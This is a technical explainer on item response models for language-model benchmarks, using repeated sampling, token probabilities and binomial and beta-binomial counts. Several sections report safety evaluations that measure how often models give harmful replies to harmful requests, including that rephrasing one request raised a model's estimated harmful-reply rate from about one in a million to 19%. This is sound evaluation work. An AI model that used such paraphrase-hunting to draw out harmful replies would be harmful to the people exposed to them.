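# Repeated sampling and token probabilities as response data for item response models of language models

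## Item response theory and the extra data a language model can give

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models for tests and questionnaires. An IRT model gives the probability of a response based on the test-taker's position on an unobserved scale and the properties of the question. Psychometricians developed IRT from the 1950s onward, and examiners use it for large admission tests such as the Graduate Record Examination. Researchers now apply it to language models, with benchmark questions in place of exam questions. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, give the usual reason, which is that accuracy weighs every question equally, whereas IRT separates the questions that nearly every model gets right or wrong from those that distinguish between models.

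An exam yields one answer per person and question. A language model can answer the same question hundreds of times, and for some models an evaluator can read the probability of each answer without sampling. IRT was developed without either kind of data.

### The response table and the two basic models

IRT starts with a table that has a row for each respondent and a column for each item. Here, a respondent is one language model with fixed weights, prompt format and sampling settings, and an item is a question or prompt. In the standard case, each cell holds a 1 or a 0.

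The response that earns a 1 depends on the test. On an arithmetic item it is the right answer, while on a safety item it is often a refusal, as Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a textbook chapter on benchmark tables, notes. The respondent's position on the hidden scale, written θ, is called its trait. A trait can be an ability, such as skill at arithmetic, or a disposition, such as readiness to refuse harmful requests. A high trait value means only that the respondent does a lot of whatever the scoring rewards. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted IRT models to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks coded this way. One benchmark gives a 1 for answering a harmless request that looks harmful, and the language models' standing on it correlated negatively (between −0.67 and −0.77) with their standing on two of the benchmarks that reward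 refusal.

The simplest IRT model is the Rasch model. It gives each item one number, its difficulty b, and puts the log-odds of a positive response at θ − b. As a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

A respondent with θ = 1 has log-odds of 1 on an item with b = 0, which gives odds of about 2.72 to 1 and p = 0.73. The same respondent has p = 0.50 on an item with b = 1 and p = 0.27 on one with b = 2. Here p is the chance of a right answer if the items are arithmetic problems, or the chance of a refusal if they are harmful requests. A "difficult" request is one that only a respondent with a strong tendency to refuse will usually turn down.

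The two-parameter logistic model, or 2PL, adds a discrimination a for each item, which controls how steeply the probability climbs as the trait rises:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

With θ = 1 and b = 0 as before, the probability is again 0.73 when a = 1, but 0.88 when a = 2 and 0.62 when a = 0.5. When θ = b, the probability is one half for any a. Under the Rasch model, the number of positive answers in a row contains all the row's information about θ, whereas the 2PL gives more weight to answers on items with higher a. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used the 2PL because the fitted discriminations in their data differed by roughly a factor of ten within every benchmark, and statistical tests rejected equal discrimination on all eight benchmarks.

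The zero of the scale is a convention, because adding 5 to every θ and every b changes no probability. In the 2PL, the unit is also a convention, because multiplying every θ and b by a positive constant and dividing every discrimination by the same constant leaves the probabilities unchanged. Differences between respondents can therefore be interpreted only relative to the items and the constraints the analyst chose.

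Both models normally assume local independence, which means that once θ is known, the answer to one item gives no further information about the answer to another. For the respondent above, the chance of a positive response to both the b = 0 item and the b = 2 item is therefore 0.73 × 0.27, or about 0.20. Answers still correlate across a population, because stronger respondents do better on both items, but the correlation should vanish among respondents with the same θ. It will not vanish if several items depend on the same reading passage or share a prompt template that suits some models better than others. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a chapter of the same textbook, lists both as common violations. Local independence lets an analyst multiply the probabilities of all the cells and search for the traits and item properties that make the observed table most probable. A single 1 or 0 reveals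 very little about the probability in its cell, but a row of several hundred cells can be enough to estimate a respondent's trait, and a long column can be enough to estimate an item's properties.

### Why a person answers each item once

The p in these formulas is the cell probability, which is the probability that this respondent gives the scored response to this item. This probability is harder to interpret for a person than for a coin, which can be tossed again. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2002), in *Functional Thought Experiments*, trace the difficulty to test theory's basic definition of a person's "true score" as the average over many repeated measurements. The repetitions must be independent, but people learn, get tired and become familiar with the test.

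The founders of the field knew this and worked around it with a thought experiment, which Paul Lazarsfeld proposed in 1959 and Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick took up in their 1968 textbook. An interviewer asks a Mr. Brown whether he favours the United Nations, washes his brain so that he forgets the question and his reply, and asks again. Mr. Brown is unsure how he feels, so his answers vary. After many rounds, the share of favourable answers is his probability of answering favourably.

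Nobody can run that experiment, and when people do retake a test, practice changes their scores. Sommer and Arendasy (2025), in *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation*, report from several meta-analyses that people who retake an ability test score higher, with mean effect sizes of 0.37 to 0.42 on an identical form and 0.22 to 0.23 on an alternate one. The gains also tend to grow with each further sitting until they level off. Part of the extra gain on identical forms comes from memory, because a person who recognises an item may recall its answer. The meta-analysis *Response Time Reduction Due to Retesting in Mental Speed Tests* limits this effect to identical forms.

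So psychometrics settled on one answer per person and item. The cell probability therefore comes only from the IRT model, and records of human testing contain no measured probability to check it against. Much of the work on language models has kept the practice of collecting one answer. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected a single response for each model and prompt, at the sampling setting that should make answers vary least.

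### What changes with a language model

A language model with fixed weights does not learn from being tested. If each query opens a fresh session, nothing carries over from earlier questions or replies, which has the same effect as the brainwashing in the Mr. Brown thought experiment. Stanford AIMS Lab concludes that an evaluator can put the same item to such a model T times, treat each answer as a draw, and estimate the cell probability directly as the share of positive answers, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T.

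Takayama and Shimizu say only that approximately independent repetitions are easier to design with language models than with people, and that separate sessions do not guarantee independence. If a model is behind a commercial interface, researchers must also assume that its weights stay fixed, because the provider can change what it serves under the same name.

Draws differ because of how language models produce text. A model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities and picks a token at random according to them. The temperature τ is a setting that divides the scores before the conversion:

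probability of token k = e^(s_k/τ) / Σ_m e^(s_m/τ)

where s_k is the score of token k and the sum runs over the vocabulary. Suppose only two tokens matter and their scores differ by 1. At τ = 1 the higher-scoring token has probability 0.73. At τ = 0.5 it has 0.88, and at τ = 2 it has 0.62. A setting of zero is shorthand for always taking the top token. A cell probability therefore belongs to a respondent at a stated temperature, and the same weights at another temperature make a different respondent.

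A refusal runs over many tokens, and temperature affects each one, so no such simple formula links τ to the chance of refusing. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured the effect on 876 harmful prompts and four small open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Another language model judged whether each reply was a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. At temperature 1.0, between 13% and 24% of prompts received more than one label across the five seeds, depending on the model. At temperature zero, 5% to 12% still did. Larsen attributes these remaining differences to hardware rounding and inconsistency in the judge. For one model, the judge's inconsistency alone explained at least 9 of the 81 prompts whose label changed at temperature zero. The label on a sampled reply to a safety item therefore reflects variability in the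 judge as well as the respondent. These rates may not hold for larger models.

An evaluator can sometimes read the probability of each answer directly, without sampling. This is possible when a system exposes its next-token probabilities and the prompt asks only for the letter of a multiple-choice option. If the correct letter has probability 0.60 and the other three have 0.12, 0.06 and 0.04, the four sum to 0.82, with the rest spread over tokens that are not options. Dividing each by 0.82 makes them sum to one and gives the correct answer 0.73. Evaluators usually call this rescaled figure the token probability of an answer.

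Many language models don't provide usable token probabilities. Takayama and Shimizu note that some commercial interfaces withhold them, and that models that reason at length before answering have no single next-token probability for the final answer. Refusal items present a similar problem, because a judge scores the whole reply and no single token stands for "refused". For most such safety items, repeated sampling is the practical way to get more information than a 1 or a 0. Even when token probabilities are available, they can be unstable. Takayama and Shimizu cite a finding by Andriushchenko and colleagues that identical queries to GPT-4 Turbo returned varying log probabilities even at temperature zero with a fixed seed.

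### One cell in three forms

A cell can therefore hold a single right-or-wrong answer, a count of positive answers out of T draws, or a number between 0 and 1. The ability item in this table is invented. Larsen reports the counts for the safety item, which is a request to reproduce a copyrighted passage.

| Item | One answer | Count | Number between 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability: a multiple-choice question | 1 (right) | 15 right out of 20 | 0.73, the token probability of the right letter |
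| Safety: a request for a copyrighted passage | 1 or 0, depending on the draw | 10 refusals out of 20 | 0.50, the share of refusals |

An evaluator who asked the safety question once would have been equally likely to record a firm refusal or a failure to refuse, and could not have learned from that one reply that the other result was possible. Ten of the twenty replies were firm refusals, seven were partial answers and three were compliant, so an analyst who scored partial answers as safe would record 17 out of 20 rather than 10. The twenty draws also pool four temperatures, so under the strict definition of a respondent they are four cells of five draws each.

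Token probabilities and averages over repeated draws both give a number between 0 and 1, but they are different kinds of data. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026) used both in *Item Response Scaling Laws*. For one experiment, they took token probabilities from several thousand checkpoints (saved stages of training). For another, they drew up to 2,500 answers per question from 12 language models on 120 questions, then averaged over the draws. Averaging discards the number of draws, T, so one refusal in two draws and 1,000 refusals in 2,000 both become 0.50, though the first is almost worthless as an estimate and the second is very good. Recording the number of refusals along with T preserves this difference, and the binomial model can use it. A token probability doesn't depend on T, but it may not equal the frequency with which the model would actually give that answer.

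### What the extra data could be measuring

Whether more data per cell helps depends on what the extra data measure and how an IRT model uses them.

The respondent with θ = 1 has a predicted probability of 0.73 on the Rasch item with b = 0. If an evaluator takes 2,000 draws and 1,000 are positive, the cell probability is very close to 0.50, and sampling chance cannot explain the shortfall. The respondent does worse on this item than its trait and the item's difficulty predict, perhaps because its training data covered the item's topic thinly. This gap between the cell probability and its prediction is an interaction. With one answer per cell, an unexpected 0 could come from an unlucky draw or from an interaction. Repeated draws separate the two, because chance averages out as the number of draws T grows, while the interaction remains. Repeated draws directly measure the cell probability,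 and how much they add about the trait depends on how closely cell probabilities follow the trait.

Mr. Brown's answers vary because he is unsure what he thinks. Test theory treats each answer's distance from his average as measurement error, but his uncertainty may be part of his attitude and worth measuring. An analyst faces the same choice, with more at stake, in deciding whether to treat the variation as error when a model refuses a dangerous request half the time.

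Evidence on whether the richer forms of response data help is mixed. Truong and colleagues argue that probabilities carry more information than right-or-wrong answers, and they build their method on that premise. However, *The Masked Advantage* (2026), a study of cultural knowledge in language models, fitted one IRT model to binary answers and another to rescaled option-token probabilities, using two estimation methods for each. The binary model predicted held-out responses better under both methods, and the authors suspect that the token probabilities were noisy and poorly calibrated. The test may have favoured the binary model, because two of the measures, accuracy and AUC (how well predictions rank right answers above wrong ones), compare predictions with right-or-wrong outcomes, the same form of data that model was fitted to.

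Whichever form an analyst prefers, item difficulties and discriminations come from comparing different respondents. Takayama and Shimizu stress that repeated queries to one fixed model may reduce noise but add no new respondents, so a thousand draws from each of ten language models still provide only ten respondents.

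## Counting repeated answers: the binomial item response model

The binomial item response model uses the number of positive answers in each cell as its data, where the Rasch model and the 2PL use a single 1 or 0. The trait and the item properties stay the same.

### The likelihood of a count

Write K for the number of positive answers among a cell's T draws. The model assumes that K follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in T tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p. The 2PL supplies p:

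ln(p / (1 − p)) = a(θ − b)

Setting a = 1 for every item gives the Rasch version. The probability of exactly K positive answers is C(T, K) · p^K · (1 − p)^(T − K), where C(T, K) is the number of orders in which K positive answers can fall among T draws. To fit the model, an analyst adds up the logarithm of this probability over all cells and searches for the traits and item properties that make the total largest. One cell contributes:

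log-likelihood = K ln p + (T − K) ln(1 − p) + ln C(T, K)

The last term doesn't involve θ, a or b, so it has no effect on the estimates. The other two terms are what the ordinary 2PL gives for T separate answers, with ln p for each positive answer and ln(1 − p) for each of the rest. An analyst with standard IRT software can therefore copy each respondent's row T times, enter one draw per copy, and get the same estimates, as long as the copies share a single θ. If the software gives each copy its own θ, it treats ten language models with 40 draws each as 400 respondents, and the item parameters look far more certain than they are.

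The order of the answers does not matter, so K and T together contain all the information the draws give about p. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026) rely on this property in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* when they fit the Rasch version to nine language models. T can also differ from cell to cell. Benchmark tables often store only the share of positive answers. Stanford AIMS Lab classes this share as a continuous response, with the code-reasoning benchmark CRUXEval (ten samples per problem) as one example. But a share of ten samples can take only eleven values, and multiplying it by ten restores the count.

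### How much one item reveals about the trait

Raising θ slightly raises p at the rate a·p(1 − p). It follows that ln p rises at the rate a(1 − p) and ln(1 − p) falls at the rate a·p. Putting these into the log-likelihood gives its slope:

slope = K·a(1 − p) − (T − K)·a·p = a(K − Tp)

The slope is zero where the expected count Tp equals the observed count K, and that is where the estimate of θ lies. Differentiating once more gives −T·a²·p(1 − p). With the sign reversed, this is the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the log-likelihood curves at its peak:

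information about θ = T·a²·p(1 − p)

One divided by its square root is the approximate standard error of θ when the item parameters are known.

If a model gives 7 positive answers in 10 draws on an item with a = 1 and b = 0, the estimated p is 0.7 and the estimated θ is ln(7/3) = 0.85. The information is 10 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 2.1, so the standard error is 1/√2.1 = 0.69. At the same p, a single draw would have a nominal standard error of 2.18. Forty draws with 28 positive answers would reduce the standard error to 0.35, since halving it takes four times as many draws. Ten draws on an item with a = 2 would also give 0.35 at the same p, because information is proportional to the square of the discrimination a.

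Information adds up over items if local independence holds. For a respondent with θ = 1 and items at b = 0, 1 and 2, all with a = 1, the cell probabilities are 0.73, 0.50 and 0.27. Ten draws on each item give a total information of 6.4 and a standard error of 0.39 for θ.

Each draw is most informative about θ when p = 0.5, and about a twenty-fifth as informative when p = 0.99. Wang and colleagues therefore kept an item only if at least one of their nine models passed it between 20% and 80% of the time. This rule is sensible for locating models on a scale, but on a refusal test it discards every request that all nine models refuse 99% of the time, and a safety evaluator may care a great deal about the other 1% of responses.

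### Binomial models for people

Wright and Masters (1982), in *Rating Scale Analysis*, derive the Rasch version of the binomial model from Georg Rasch's model for a single attempt and credit it to Rasch (1972) and David Andrich (1978). They call it the Binomial Trials model and suggest it for tests of physical skill, where the examiner counts how often a person hits a target or catches a beanbag in a fixed number of attempts.

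They also write the model as a series of steps. The step from k − 1 to k successes has difficulty b + ln(k / (T − k + 1)), so with three attempts the steps lie at −1.10, 0 and 1.10 relative to b. The analyst doesn't estimate these distances because the assumption of independent attempts fixes them. Linacre (1999), in *Poisson and Binomial Trials Discrimination*, notes that an item can have a discrimination parameter that acts on these fixed steps, and the model still belongs to the Rasch family. This parameter differs from the a of the 2PL, which multiplies θ − b.

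Unlike a beanbag throw, most test questions have an answer that people can remember. Practice and memory effects kept psychometricians to one answer per item, so the Binomial Trials model was little used. Other binomial models for people don't require anyone to answer the same question twice. In the binomial error model of Keats and Lord, the "trials" are different items. Wiley, Martin and colleagues (2015), in *A New Extension of the Binomial Error Model for Responses to Items*, explain that the model's latent variable can be read as the probability of a given response to an arbitrary item. Andrich's *A binomial latent trait model for the study of Likert‐style attitude questionnaires* (1978) applies the binomial form to attitude items with ordered answer categories, such as "disagree", "neutral" and "agree".

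### Nine language models, forty draws

Wang and colleagues fitted the binomial model to counts of repeated answers. They sampled 40 answers per item from each of nine open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, and fitted separate scales for refusing harmful requests, over-refusing harmless ones, following constrained instructions and resisting sycophancy (giving in to pressure from a user who is mistaken). The item sets contained 183 to 416 items. When the true pass probability is 0.5, the pass rate observed over 40 draws has a standard error of 0.079.

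Wang and colleagues' most useful check was to drop one model, refit the other eight and see how far the item difficulties moved. The ordering of the items barely changed, with rank correlations of at least 0.978. Depending on the category, the median shift in difficulty was 0.08 to 0.12 on the log-odds scale, and the 95th percentile was 0.34 to 0.52. They then simulated data from the fitted model to estimate how much the difficulties would move through sampling chance alone. The observed medians were 2.5 to 3.6 times the average simulated values.

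So the difficulties depended on which nine models were in the panel, by more than the binomial model allows. Extra draws cannot remove that dependence, because they only give a more precise estimate of how these nine models respond to an item. The item's difficulty for language models in general also depends on how other models would respond. Takayama and Shimizu apply the same reasoning to their standard errors for item parameters by treating all the answers from one respondent as a single cluster. They add that related language models may violate even the assumption that different respondents are independent. In the panel of Wang and colleagues, three of the nine models belong to the Gemma family and three to the Qwen family.

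### When repeated draws are independent

In the information formula, T draws carry T times the information of one draw. This holds only if the draws are independent and have the same p.

If an evaluator asks the same question ten times in one conversation instead of in fresh sessions, the second answer comes from a prompt that contains the first. The model may then be more likely to repeat its earlier answer, or to change it because the repeated question suggests it was wrong. Either way, the ten answers no longer have the same success probability p. The same problem arises if the evaluator asks for ten answers in a single reply.

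Caching can do more damage, because some systems store the reply to a request and return it when an identical request arrives. Ten requests then produce one draw and nine copies, so the count in the cell is 0 or 10 whatever p is. Reusing a random seed can have the same effect. Another kind of caching stores only the intermediate computation on the prompt and samples each reply anew, which saves money without making the draws dependent. Long replies that match word for word at a high temperature suggest that the system is returning stored replies.

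The binomial IRT model also assumes that draws are independent given θ. Draws that are independent given p can violate this assumption, because all the draws in a cell share its interaction, which the model omits. The counts then vary around the fitted probabilities more than the model predicts, and its standard errors are too small.

### Fifty generations per prompt

The best-known argument for repeated draws in benchmarking uses a simpler model with no trait in it. Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025), in *Beyond the Singular*, consider one language model and n prompts. Each prompt has its own probability of a correct answer, which comes from a distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and each of the T draws is right with that probability. The benchmark score is the average over all nT answers. Its variance has two parts:

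variance of the score = (μ − μ² − σ²) / (nT) + σ² / n

The first part comes from chance variation within prompts and shrinks as T grows. The second comes from which prompts are in the benchmark, and more draws do not reduce it.

Zhang and colleagues tested four open models (Llama 3.1 at 8 and 70 billion parameters, Qwen 2.5 7B and Ministral 8B) on four benchmarks of 541 to 12,187 prompts. They took 50 draws per prompt at temperature 0.7, plus one answer made by always choosing the top token. Some results for Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points with standard errors in brackets:

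| Benchmark | Prompts | Top-token score | Average of 50 draws | Best minus worst single-draw run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1,319 | 86.1 (0.95) | 85.6 (0.68) | 18.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 541 | 74.5 (1.87) | 71.1 (1.51) | 8.3 |
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 756 | 24.8 (1.65) | 29.0 (1.00) | 8.2 |

The top-token score was 3.4 points above the sampled average on IFEval and 4.2 points below it on MuSR. More draws at temperature 0.7 won't close these gaps, because the two scores estimate different quantities. On GSM8K, the reported figures imply that no number of draws on these prompts could reduce the standard error below about 0.67, so 50 draws had already removed nearly all the error that repeated sampling can remove.

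Zhang and colleagues take the last column as evidence that a single generation is unreliable. Llama 3.1 8B's 18.6-point gap on GSM8K is too large for that explanation. If the gap covers all 50 runs, their variance formula predicts about 3.1 points. It predicts 2.3 for Qwen and 3.0 for Ministral, close to the reported 2.3 and 3.1. Unless the 18.6 is a mistake, something other than independent sampling, such as a formatting or scoring fault, probably affected many of Llama's answers in the same run. An average over 50 draws would hide a bad run, so evaluators should record which run each draw came from.

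Zhang and colleagues also point out that the Rasch model is a special case of their setup. But with one respondent, any set of probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 fits it perfectly if each item's difficulty b is chosen to match, so the fit doesn't test the Rasch model. Zhang and colleagues prefer a difficulty specific to the language model under study, since an easy question for one model can be hard for another. A shared difficulty requires several respondents and the assumption that each item has the same b for all of them.

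Their counts also helped find faulty prompts, because a very low count from a strong respondent can mean that the answer key is wrong. They checked by hand 18 GSM8K prompts that Llama 3.1 70B answered consistently but got right at most 10% of the time, and found that 44% were mislabelled or ambiguous.

### Counts of 0 or T, and the need for a prior

If all ten answers are positive, the log-likelihood is 10 ln p, which keeps rising as θ rises, so the estimate of θ goes to infinity. If none are positive, it goes to negative infinity. One such cell is harmless if the respondent has mixed results on other items, but a respondent that passes every draw on every item has no finite estimate. The difficulty of a request that every respondent refuses every time also has no finite estimate.

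The usual remedy is a prior, a distribution that describes which values of θ are plausible before any data are seen. With a = 1, b = 0 and a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the most probable value of θ after ten correct answers out of ten is 1.63. If the prior's standard deviation is 2, the estimate rises to 2.65. The data rule out low values, but the prior largely determines how high the estimate goes, so an evaluator who reports such a θ should report the prior too.

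Priors can also go directly on the cell probabilities. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) proposes this as a replacement for pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For a single question, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which shrinks large differences in p. With k = 8, a p of 0.3 gives 0.94 and a p of 0.6 gives 0.999. The paper uses a uniform prior on p, so K successes in T draws give a posterior mean of (K + 1)/(T + 2), and then averages over questions. It calculates the uncertainty with exact formulas, whereas the textbook normal interval shrinks to zero width when every answer is the same.

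Under the uniform prior, this method ranks models in the same order as average accuracy. Hariri and colleagues tested it on eleven language models and four sets of competition mathematics problems, with 80 trials per problem. They measured how many trials each method needed before its ranking settled on the final ranking, which was the ranking by average accuracy over all 80 trials. On one set their method needed about 44 trials on average and pass@k about 70, while on another the figures were 27 and 49. This comparison favours their method, because it always agrees with average accuracy. They found the same pattern in simulations with known success probabilities, but there too the target was the average probability. An evaluator who wants to know whether at least one of eight attempts will succeed still has a reason to use pass@k.

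The method extends to more than two outcomes, which suits safety data. The earlier request for a copyrighted passage drew 10 refusals, 7 partial answers and 3 compliant ones. The uniform prior adds one to each count. If a refusal scores 1, a partial answer 0.5 and a compliant answer 0, the estimate is (11 + 0.5 × 8)/23 = 0.65, against a raw average of 0.68. Unlike an IRT model, this method estimates each question separately and does not use a shared trait or difficulty parameters to pool information across questions.

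A uniform prior is a poor choice for rare events. If none of ten draws is harmful, the posterior mean is 1/12, or about 8%. Averaging these posterior means over hundreds of such requests would give a harmful-reply rate of about 8% for a model that never produced a harmful reply.

### Rare harmful replies

If none of 100 draws gives a harmful reply, the 95% upper limit on p is about 0.03, because at p = 0.03 the chance of seeing none would be 0.97^100, or about 5%. After T harmless draws, the limit is about 3/T. To rule out a rate above one in a million, an evaluator would need about three million draws, all harmless. At a million requests a day, a rate of one in a million would produce one harmful reply a day on average.

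In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much is missed by sampling only one answer per request. They gave five open models 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak (wording designed to defeat safety training), and sampled 10,000 answers per request at temperature 1.0. Another language model judged the answers.

| Model | Requests with a harmful top-token reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 draws |
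|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column is sensitive to judge error. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, about 63% of requests would show a false hit in 10,000 draws. Wang and colleagues note more generally that repetition reduces sampling noise but not a judge's systematic bias. If the judge wrongly flagged replies at the same rate for every model, that rate could be no higher than about 2 in 100,000, or Olmo would show hits on more than 17.9% of requests. Judge error alone is therefore unlikely to explain Llama 3.1 8B's 74%, unless the judge errs more often on that model's style of reply.

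With few draws, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful replies to fewer requests than Qwen, but after 1,000 draws it had done so for more. In a Rasch model or a 2PL with positive discriminations, the respondent with the stronger tendency to refuse has the lower chance of a harmful reply on every request, so the order of the two models should be the same for any number of draws T. If the reversal is not due to chance, one trait value per model cannot describe both the common replies and the rare ones.

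Angell and colleagues match brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer draws. They sample from an altered copy of the model that misbehaves more often, then weight each reply by how much more or less likely the original model was to produce it. They can estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000 from 500 draws. The method requires access to the model's weights. Its output is a weighted average, not a count, so an analyst can't enter it in the binomial likelihood as K out of T.

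A cell probability applies to only one wording of a question, however precisely it is estimated. Angell and colleagues had a language model write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, with no attempt to get around safety training. For a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, they estimated Phi-4's chance of a harmful reply at about 1 in a million, so ten thousand draws would probably have included no harmful replies. For the worst of the 25 paraphrases, the estimate was 19%.

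Some researchers therefore extrapolate from tested requests to untested ones. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found that the largest probability of a bad reply grows predictably with the number of requests examined, and used this to forecast risks for up to a thousand times as many requests as they tested. According to Angell and colleagues, that work saved computation by using the probability of one fixed harmful text, rather than sampling, to approximate the probability of any harmful reply. Angell and colleagues instead used their own estimates from 30% of their paraphrases, and predicted the worst cases among the other 70% fairly accurately. Both sets of paraphrases came from the same 309 requests and the same paraphrasing model, so this was an easier test than predicting what real users will ask.

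## When counts scatter more than the binomial model allows

Under the binomial model, every cell probability lies exactly on the curve set by the respondent's trait and the item's parameters. Real cell probabilities fall above and below that curve, so counts can scatter more widely than the model predicts, which statisticians call overdispersion.

### The beta-binomial model

The beta-binomial model keeps the Rasch or 2PL formula for the fitted probability p, but lets each cell's own probability differ from it. The cell's probability comes from a beta distribution, a family of curves on the range from 0 to 1, with parameters κp and κ(1 − p). Its mean is p and its variance is p(1 − p)/(κ + 1), so a large concentration κ keeps the cells close to the fitted curve. Given the cell's own probability, the T draws are independent. The number of positive answers K then has

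variance of K = T·p(1 − p)·[1 + (T − 1)/(κ + 1)]

The part before the bracket is the binomial variance. With T = 10, p = 0.5 and κ = 4, that part is 2.5 and the bracket is 1 + 9/5 = 2.8, so the total variance is 7.0. Extreme counts also become much more common. The chance of 0 or 10 positive answers rises from 0.2% under the binomial model to 7.7%.

*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) derives that 1/(κ + 1) is also the correlation between any two draws in the same cell, usually written ρ. When κ = 4 and p = 0.5, two draws match 60% of the time instead of 50%. When κ is small, draws within a cell therefore match more often than the binomial model allows, and the counts scatter more widely around the fitted curve.

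Using one κ for the whole table is a strong assumption. With κ = 15, the cells' log-odds have a standard deviation of about 0.53 where the fitted p is 0.5, but about 1.6 where it is 0.05. An analyst could instead add a normally distributed interaction with the same variance on the log-odds scale for every cell, which would imply much less scatter on items the respondent rarely passes. Hinde and Demétrio (1998) point out in *Overdispersion* that different mechanisms for extra scatter can imply different relations between the mean and the variance. The choice can matter a good deal for refusal tests, where many cells lie near 0 or 1.

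### Why single answers cannot show the scatter

When T = 1, the term (T − 1)/(κ + 1) is zero for every κ. The single answer is positive with probability p, as in the ordinary Rasch model or 2PL, so the model fits a table with one answer per cell equally well with κ = 0.5 and κ = 500.

Evaluators who use variance components instead of an IRT model face the same limit. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), which studies benchmarks that a language model scores, uses three runs per cell because one run cannot separate residual noise from the cell's own departure. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) reports the same confounding in agent leaderboards, and adds that separating out unstable grading would ideally require grading the same output more than once. Even with repeated grading, if a judge consistently misreads one model's replies to an item, the error would look like an interaction.

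In principle, two draws per cell are enough to estimate κ. The rows and columns of the table determine the fitted p, and how often the two draws match then determines ρ.

### Two causes that give the same counts

An interaction is one cause of overdispersion, and it persists over time. A cell probability that is below the fitted curve today will still be below it next week.

Counts also scatter more when runs depend on one another. Suppose an agent's task requires a website that is down while the evaluator collects ten draws. All ten fail, although the agent would pass half the time on an ordinary day. A safety filter that a provider switches on for one afternoon could similarly shift all the draws on a refusal item. In both cases the cell's probability averages out to the fitted value over time, but the draws in one batch share a temporary departure from it.

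If the temporary departures follow the same beta distribution as the interactions would, the counts in a single batch have exactly the same distribution under either cause, so no statistical test on them can separate the two. Adding a second batch from a different time makes it possible to separate them, as these figures for T = 10, p = 0.5 and κ = 4 show.

| Quantity | All scatter from interactions | All scatter from dependence within batches |
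|---|---|---|
| Variance of counts across cells, one batch | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Average variance of counts across batches, same cell | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Correlation between a cell's counts in two batches | 0.71 | 0 |
| Share of positive answers after many batches | the cell's own value | 0.5 |

Interactions persist across batches, so they account for 5.0 of the 7.0 in the first row, and chance accounts for the remaining 2.0. When both interaction and dependence are present, the agreement between draws from different batches estimates the interaction, and any further agreement between draws from the same batch estimates the dependence.

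The batches must differ in whatever might cause the dependence. A stored reply returned in both batches still looks like an interaction, while an unannounced model update between batches looks like dependence. A disturbance that affects all of a respondent's items equally is harder to notice. It makes the estimate of θ wrong without causing overdispersion within a single batch, so the analyst can detect it only by running another batch.

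*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) shows how little one batch can establish. The researchers ran programming problems five times per model and prompt, but sent all five runs in the same batch job, so the run numbers are labels with no known order in time. They found that pass rates differed by at most 1.4 percentage points between run numbers, and that runs with neighbouring numbers agreed no more often than other pairs. They acknowledge that neither check could detect drift over the hours of the job or a stored reply that came back every time. They recommend recording the time of each request or interleaving the requests.

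### What fitted models have found

Buran and Čadek (2026), in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, fitted a Rasch model with a single κ to results from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and Toolathlon, a benchmark of tasks for agents that use software tools. On both, the beta-binomial version fitted markedly better than the binomial one. The ranking of the agents hardly changed (correlation of at least 0.995), but standard methods substantially understated the uncertainty. One would expect both results, because a shared κ widens every respondent's interval without changing the formula for p. The ranking can therefore stay the same even when the apparent gaps between neighbours no longer exceed the error.

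Buran and Čadek introduce the model by observing that repeated evaluations often vary more than binomial sampling predicts. A low κ alone does not establish this. If interactions cause the scatter, repeated evaluations of the same items vary slightly less than the fitted binomial model predicts, because draws vary less when their probabilities are far from 0.5. In the example above, the average variance of a single draw around its cell's own probability is 0.20, compared with 0.25 at p = 0.5. Only dependence within batches makes whole evaluations vary more from one occasion to the next.

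The same group's supplement to *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) compares the two likelihoods. The benchmark has 95 code-analysis tasks, and ten language models attempted each task four times under two prompt conditions. The comparison uses the expected log predictive density (ELPD), which estimates how well each fitted model would predict observations left out of the fit. Higher values are better.

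| IRT model | ELPD | Shortfall from the best (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Rasch, beta-binomial | −1,769.1 | – |
| 2PL, beta-binomial | −1,774.7 | 5.6 (6.3) |
| 2PL, binomial | −1,879.5 | 110.4 (21.1) |
| Rasch, binomial | −1,924.1 | 155.0 (21.4) |

Both binomial versions are worse by more than five standard errors. Adding a discrimination for each item improves the ELPD by about 45 under the binomial likelihood but not at all under the beta-binomial, so the extra parameters in the binomial 2PL were probably absorbing some of the scatter between cells. An analyst should therefore allow for overdispersion before interpreting differences in a. The result doesn't show that items in general discriminate equally, because each item's discrimination was estimated from only ten language models.

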